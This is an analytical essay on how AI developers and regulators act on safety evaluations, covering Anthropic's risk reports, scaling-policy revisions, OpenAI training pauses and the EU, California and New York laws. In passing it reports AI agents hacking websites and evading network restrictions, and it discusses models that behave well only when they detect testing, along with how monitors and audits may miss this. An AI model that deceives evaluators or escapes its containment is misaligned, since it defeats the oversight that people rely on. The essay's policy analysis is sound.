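In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Mowshowitz also points out that a model with context-dependent misalignment might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. An audit would have great difficulty finding this kind of misalignment, because a model that was aware of the audit would not show the behavior.

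Anthropic calls its audit an alignment assessment. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) made the assessment one of its main claims. In August, the assessment was Claim 3.4, one of four supports for Claim 3. Anthropic judged pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on the assessment, "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two supports. Based on all four together, it judged pervasive misalignment "very unlikely".

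But both supports rely on Claim 1, so they are not independent. Anthropic is reassured by the good behavior of earlier models because it believes it would have noticed bad behavior, and the assessment also depends on noticing bad behavior. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities.

Claim 1 may also be harder to defend for later models. UK AISI reported in December that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. That doesn't refute the claim for Mythos 5 or Model 2, but Anthropic can't assume it holds for their successors.

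Anthropic believes evaluation awareness only partly undermines the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine it much more, especially if the model is dangerous. This is a good objection because an audit's sensitivity depends on how dangerous models behave in it. A harmless model that recognizes a test has little to hide, so the small effect of awareness on harmless models may be a poor guide to its effect on a dangerous one. Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic, knowing what it will measure, may unintentionally train toward it. Claude raised the same concern in a review of the argument that Anthropic published as part of the report.

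Anthropic's record of noticing problems is mixed. Mowshowitz refers to an evaluation in which Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after the attack by OpenAI's agents.

In August, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low". It had rated the risk "very low" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in an April update on a model called Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. By Mowshowitz's account, the claims themselves pointed to a very low risk, and Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The incidents therefore seem to have affected the rating more than any result of the alignment assessment.

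A clean assessment could hardly have changed the decision to use these models. A post on the Redwood Research blog argues that current assessments aren't critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone assesses them. If a developer starts from such a low probability, only an alarming result could change its decision. To know whether an alarm would be convincing enough, the developer needs the audit's false alarm rate, which AuditBench does not provide.

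### METR's review

On October 20, METR published an outside review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers did not change any of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

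*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the reviewers as questioning Anthropic's method but agreeing that the risk is low. That agreement is useful to someone deciding about Mythos 5 or Model 2. It is less useful for the next model, because Anthropic will have to make the argument again with new evidence, and a flawed method could then give the wrong answer.

The limited access also matters because a reviewer who reads only the report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't check whether the auditors overlooked something in the transcripts. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and some additional information. Anthropic revised that report within weeks, and METR also reviewed the new version. METR expects different terms for its future work with the company.

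The October review came 67 days after the report appeared, and Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily by then. The review could influence later decisions, but it came too late to inform the decision to start using the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of the report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so by August.

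### Which result would have stopped a deployment?

Anthropic reviews models before it deploys them internally, and the August report has a section on that process. But none of the eight claims, as worded, specifies an audit result that would have stopped Anthropic from deploying Model 2 internally. The claims describe degrees of confidence, and reasonable people could disagree about which finding would change "very unlikely" to "unlikely", or what should happen if it did.

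Reviewers can refuse a deployment without a written rule, and Anthropic may have had an internal one. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether the models passed a demanding review or whether almost any result would have been acceptable. Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic would change or otherwise get around a risk threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, but would act cautiously if a model was obviously risky and still technically below the threshold.

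The Mythos 5 incidents give some idea of which test results were not enough to stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The model reasoned toward conclusions that suited it, and it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so its tests had found these tendencies before the incidents, and the company had continued to use and release models.

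Releasing the model was not necessarily a mistake. Most users never put a model in a position to attack anyone, and the UK AISI test combined live internet access with disabled safeguards. Withholding the model would have denied it to everyone because of a problem that mostly arises in unusual conditions.

The evidence would have been better suited to a smaller decision. At the time, UK AISI's standard practice was to give models internet access during hacking tests, which it has since stopped doing. If evaluators had agreed beforehand to deny live internet access in such tests to any model known to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, the findings in the system cards would have been enough to trigger the rule, without anyone having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Audits may be more useful for decisions about permissions and monitoring than for deciding whether to deploy a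 model at all.

A developer could also write down when a clean audit of a new model would justify loosening restrictions. For example, it could require auditors to first find planted behaviors in at least 80% of trials on reference models. The audit might still miss a natural tendency that is better hidden than the planted ones, but the rule would prevent the developer from relying on an audit that too often misses behaviors researchers know are there. On AuditBench's hardest models, none of the tools came close to 80%.

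## What AI companies do with the results

A decision rule matters most when the company that wrote it gets a result it doesn't like. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frontier safety frameworks, and by the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had made enough public decisions to compare with their rules.

### How the frameworks turn results into decisions

All three frameworks set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a company should have once a model reaches them. They differ in what the company has promised to do at a threshold and in who judges whether a model has reached it.

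Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements and covers internal use of models only in some cases. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

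A company can also stop tracking a danger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it through usage rules. OpenAI could still test for persuasion, but no score would trigger safeguards under the framework.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model has reached a level, an internal governance body must judge its safety case adequate before general release. Outsiders may not learn how much such a document mattered, as the reviewers of the company's safety case on scheming found.

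Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve each report and decide whether its evidence justifies further development and deployment. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models.

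Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Under the policy's external review procedure, reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it, so their criticism is more likely to affect the next decision than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

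### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central promise of the policy's first version was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Capability levels, required safeguards and the promise to pause |
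| 2.0, October 2024 | An argument that a model is far enough from a threshold replaces prespecified tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research; no more promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic's own plans become separate from its advice to the industry; it drops the unilateral promise to pause |
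| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold; Anthropic states that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Another change to the AI research threshold |

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. In one field, the tests weren't designed to show the required safety margin, which had to cover models trained with up to six times as much effective computing power. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

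Anthropic responded by tracking compliance better and loosening the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates because the science of evaluation wasn't advanced enough to set a precise one. It also stopped specifying tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

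This is evidence against a strict version of decision-first design. Anthropic could still name the decision and the options, but it found that committing in advance to a particular test and result tied it to outdated methods. Without a stated result, however, the quality of the decision depends much more on who makes it.

In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2024 version, one participant objected to the chief executive's role in deployment decisions because the chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to deploy models. Another replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified any evaluations either, and that the chief executive would only approve or reject a written case that a model was below the threshold. A written case gives colleagues something to criticize, but a chief executive with an incentive to deploy can still accept a weak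 one.

The May 2025 change is a harder test of Anthropic's good faith. The company narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That argument is plausible, but a standard is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it just before it takes effect.

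### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said the new version was based on more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

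Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has a weakness, which is that every developer can use it. If each one continues because the others might, nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer a general pause. Anthropic tried to deal with this through two conditional commitments to delay its work:

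1. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
2. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk.

Neither commitment covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, which may be when a pause is most needed. The second commitment would not apply if even one company were secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to its judgment.

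In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision.

### Redefining the thresholds

Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model by its threshold for automated AI research. This definition determines when the two commitments to delay can apply, and it affects when external review is mandatory. Anthropic must arrange an external review if a Risk Report on such a model leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

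Before the February rewrite, the policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one anyway. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

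The current version has no entry-level threshold. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress at least doubles, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further as a result.

In April, Anthropic explained that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. Suppose AI normally advances each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of progress would then equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and a model would have to help achieve that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less.

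The July revision concerned a case in which AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress slow down. For example, capabilities might at first improve by 10 points a year. Later, people alone would manage only 4 points a year, but AI tools add 6, so the total is still 10. This doesn't meet the threshold, even though progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the pace may stay constant.

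That reasoning fits the threat, but it also lets a company depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, so its Risk Reports should still discuss sabotage by those systems, but the commitments to delay would not apply.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. Since May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons has applied to models that a well-funded team could use in place of a specialist it would otherwise need, one of only a few hundred in the world. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

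The new threshold is more specific about the attacker and the bottleneck, as Gekker and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases in risk from going unnoticed, but evaluators would still have to infer from proxies whether a model has reached the threshold. It is also unclear whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach than the old one, because it covers smaller teams but requires more help from the model.

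Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to less than it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of AI. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. That would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding level defined by the research organization RAND.

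### Deciding whether to continue training

A rule about releases can't prevent harm from a model still in development. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training after the attack on Hugging Face and shifted resources to safety.

OpenAI paused frontier training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes a more recent incident, on September 20, in which an agent used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. Although its reward system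 already penalized such escapes, OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more alignment measures.

OpenAI said it would resume frontier training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, describes the return to training. Outsiders could see that the company had added defenses, but they couldn't use the original condition to check whether it had added enough.

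Three days after the second pause began, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They concern the decision to start or continue a run of reinforcement learning. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the process works like this:

1. The team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
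3. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI makes the senior leader in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and includes this responsibility in performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company is supposed to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

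Individual vetoes are useful because one worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. But the reviewers all work for the company and rely on much of the same evidence, so their three approvals are not independent. The guidelines, as reported, also specify who can stop a run but not what test result should make them do so.

The automatic pause is closer to a decision rule, since it needs no judgment about the company's interests. However, it triggers only if staff fail to respond, whatever the model has done. In the September 20 escape, reviewers got the alert within minutes, so if they had acknowledged it promptly, this rule alone would not have stopped the run.

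OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18), OpenAI divides the path from training to release into three stages. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

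日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives two details that an auditor could check. Training takes place offline, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, alerts took up to 18 minutes to reach a person, so faster detection would probably help more than a faster stop. The automatic stop doesn't require waiting for a person, but it works only after the monitor has detected the problem.

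### Decisions on the public record

OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. Jain's statement implies that OpenAI had a standard, but it doesn't show whether the company set it before seeing the results.

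Anthropic also slowed down without citing a threshold. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

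Amodei also announced a pause on general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. This has the form of a decision rule, with an action and a condition for ending it. To check it, outsiders would need to know what level of filter performance is good enough.

The table lists documented cases where safety evidence or concerns led to action. "None known" means no earlier rule is public, though the company may have had one internally.

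| Case | Evidence | Rule beforehand? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Tests could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Yes, capability thresholds | Released them with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic found the AI research threshold increasingly hard to rule out | A promise made with the previous model | Published a sabotage report |
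| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | None known | Paused some frontier training |
| Astra, August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Yes, a capability threshold | Paused work that lacked stricter security and slowed the release |
| Astra, September 1 | The model attacked hardened systems | Yes, but judging the safeguards took discretion | Rated it Critical and limited advanced cybersecurity use |
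| OpenAI training, September 25 | An agent escaped its network restrictions | None known | Paused training and abandoned one run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Concerns about persistence and unauthorized behavior | A "bar" with no known details | Delayed the release |
| GPT-6.2, October to November | SecureBio found that an early version refused 2.1% of certain dangerous requests | None known | Changed the model before release |
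| Anthropic training, November 30 | No incident; a wish to improve security and alignment | None known | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic releases, November 30 | Misuse filters needed improvement | None known | Paused general release of new frontier models |

The clearest public rules were for dangerous capabilities. Most of the rows about unwanted behavior have no known rule, which is consistent with how hard it is to say in advance how much misbehavior an alignment audit should tolerate.

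Astra is the best evidence that a rule set in advance can change what a company does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported the slowdown on August 7. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence for a Critical rating as preliminary. OpenAI had therefore accepted a delay because Astra might warrant that rating, when it could have argued for waiting until the evidence was firmer. It might have done the same without a framework, since the Hugging Face attack had just shown what its agents could do. But Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown, which suggests that the rule mattered.

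A threshold can force a company to discuss a model's risks and safeguards without determining what the company decides. Under the rule, OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra met the definition of Critical and whether its new safeguards were good enough, and both judgments affected the launch.

Anthropic's November delay complicates the case against its February rewrite, which dropped the company's promise to pause. The lack of a promise didn't prevent a delay nine months later. Still, a competitor or regulator can't plan around a voluntary delay, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what would cause the next one.

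### What outsiders cannot see

The table probably overrepresents decisions to slow down, because companies have good reason to announce them. Outsiders can see that a company released a model, but not whether test results nearly prevented the release. The public record may also omit cases where an executive vetoed a training run or a team abandoned a model after a bad result.

Leaks partly reveal decisions in the other direction. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule. The dissent report in the September guidelines would make such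 a warning a formal part of the process, but only if its writer knows about the problem and the leaders take it seriously.

Companies can also reorganize the people responsible for testing. Goryachev (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and moved its biological and cybersecurity evaluations to staff in several other teams. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible when a result is worrying, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI tests less.

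Even a public decision may not take effect everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. The stricter safeguards that the company introduced in May 2025 included filters to block help with biological weapons, but the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations, so nobody could find the problem in the usual records.

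Anthropic later had a model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. The small remainder is reassuring, though the count depends on how well the model detected dangerous conversations. For 11 months the company had followed its rule only in part, but anyone comparing the 2025 test results with the announced safeguards would have concluded that it had complied.

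Anthropic's policy provides some checks on failures like this. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The board hears about reported violations every quarter, but Anthropic says only that it "may" tell the public about serious ones.

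A company could make its decisions easier to verify without publishing sensitive details. Before testing a model, it could give an outside auditor a sealed copy of its decision rule, including the result that would delay or restrict the release. The auditor could later check whether the company had followed the rule or changed it after seeing the scores.

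## Evaluations in law and government

A company that writes its own decision rule can change the rule when it gets an unwelcome result. A law can prevent this by requiring the company to act on certain results. If the law only requires the company to publish its results, the company still decides how to respond, although publicity may affect its decision.

The table compares the main laws, the government institutes that test models, and a law that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026.

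| Regime | Public decision a test can inform | Who sets the threshold | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Whether the European Commission demands changes to a model or restricts it | The developer for its own choices, the Commission for enforcement | The developer must reduce the risk before continuing; the Commission can restrict the model and fine the developer |
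| California's SB 53 | Whether to penalize a developer for breaking its own safety framework | The developer | Disclosure, plus whatever the framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whether to penalize a developer for failing to disclose | The developer | Disclosure |
| UK and US testing institutes | None that they can make themselves | Nobody | Advice to the developer, publication, or a warning to the rest of government |
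| Amodei's proposal | Whether to block a release or training run, or delay a model's use in AI research | A government agency | A block or a wait |

### The European Union

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk, so the rules can apply before anyone has tested the model. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

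Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which creates a presumption that they comply. Its safety chapter asks them to make a decision in four steps:

1. Define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
2. Explain which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests.
3. Evaluate the model against these criteria.
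4. Continue developing, selling or using the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Otherwise, reduce the risk first, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

The code requires action, which resembles decision-first design. It also limits a developer's freedom to ignore a danger, because every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, a signatory, dropped persuasion from its framework but must still consider manipulation under the code.

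The developer still chooses which risks are acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the code calls for a justification but leaves developers a lot of discretion over what counts as adequate. Some important choices also look like technical details. For example, when measuring what GPT-6 Astra could do, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines might have been able to help. This adjustment raised Astra's TroubleshootingBench score from 48% to 63%, enough on its own to cross a hypothetical threshold of 55%.

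Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers (Article 91 of the EU AI Act), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). If one of its evaluations raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

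A government test can therefore lead to binding action in the EU. No particular score triggers that action, which gives the Commission room to respond to new dangers but makes its decisions hard to predict. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission may be examining one that millions of people already use. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, which could give the Commission earlier warning.

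### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

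California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework to delay any model above a certain score, California can enforce that promise, even though SB 53 itself does not require developers to hold back a model because of a test result.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change their frameworks at any time, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, the month after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no sign that the law influenced it, but a company that wanted to avoid penalties could do the same.

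*Trust but Verify*, a study of the law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes this approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. California has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. Almost any test result is compatible with a promise of only "appropriate safeguards", but a regulator can check a promise that a model will refuse 99% of a specified set of requests.

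Singer and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policies, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. That evidence would inform the decision whether to pass stricter laws, but SB 53 doesn't specify what evidence would justify them. The study recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic or at the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so they have a stake in the subject as well as a good knowledge of it.

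California may also have to change which models the law covers. In a December 2026 paper on measuring AI progress, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If Kaplan and the law count operations the same way, several of the world's most capable models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. They would still exceed the EU's threshold, which is lower.

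The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

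The amendments replaced a ban with a disclosure requirement. The ban would have been difficult to apply because it didn't define an unreasonable risk, and a court might have had to define it after a disaster. But it would have given the state grounds to act against a model that its developer considered safe enough. According to Singer and colleagues, Illinois also has a framework similar to California's.

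### Institutes that can test but not block

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models by agreement with their developers. Neither can order a company to delay or change a model. They can tell the developer about a problem, publish their findings, or warn officials who have more power.

Reporting a problem to the developer can be enough when it is specific and fixable. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, although the product was already public. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards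 against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

Anthropic described a larger change the same month. The institutes had tested versions of the filters that protect its models and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards rather than blocking that one technique. These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. The accounts describe repairs to safeguards, and no company in these cases withheld a model because of an institute's result.

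A worrying capability result is harder for an institute to use, since the developer can't patch an ability like a software flaw. *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter article, describes a 32-step simulated cyberattack that the UK institute uses as a test. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step in at least one of ten attempts. That would be a good reason to consider restricting the model, but the institute could only argue for a restriction to people with the authority to impose one.

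The institutes also depend on developers for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and that days later the company committed to having outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic may have had a good reason. But when access is voluntary, a developer can avoid a test because it fears the result, and the public can't tell that from a scheduling problem.

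Governments can restrict models by other means. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, says that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then limited access to OpenAI's. Parekh doesn't cite a test result as the reason, so this is evidence of the government's power over models but not of the influence of CAISI's testing.

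### A wait before new models help build their successors

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a pause in AI development but calls for the law to go further. It proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI, and a way to pace progress at the frontier.

Under some proposals, test results could lead to strong action. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes a system in which government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. To control the pace of frontier development, Amodei would rather stop models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards than cap the computing power used in research. Unlike a cap, which would slow every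 project equally, a threshold rewards a company for improving its safeguards.

Under the speed limit, a company that trains a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one, so that each model could not immediately speed up work on its successor. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

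Anthropic's commitment, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is a rare case of a decision proposed before anyone has built the test for it. The options are clear, either to use the model for AI research now or to wait, but the trigger is much less clear. The commitment covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", which could include a model that is slightly better at one task, or only a model that is much stronger overall.

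The rule also has to define AI research. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software might call the work maintenance, even if the fix makes the next model better. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address this problem for limits on computing power in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects. In setting the definition, they weigh the harm from each kind of mistake, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

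If the wait is a fixed number of days, tests during that time can't change how long it lasts. A developer could discover on day 50 that the model sabotages research and still be free to use it on day 61, unless another rule applies. Amodei's capability thresholds could be that other rule. Alternatively, the law could end the wait only when the model passes certain tests.

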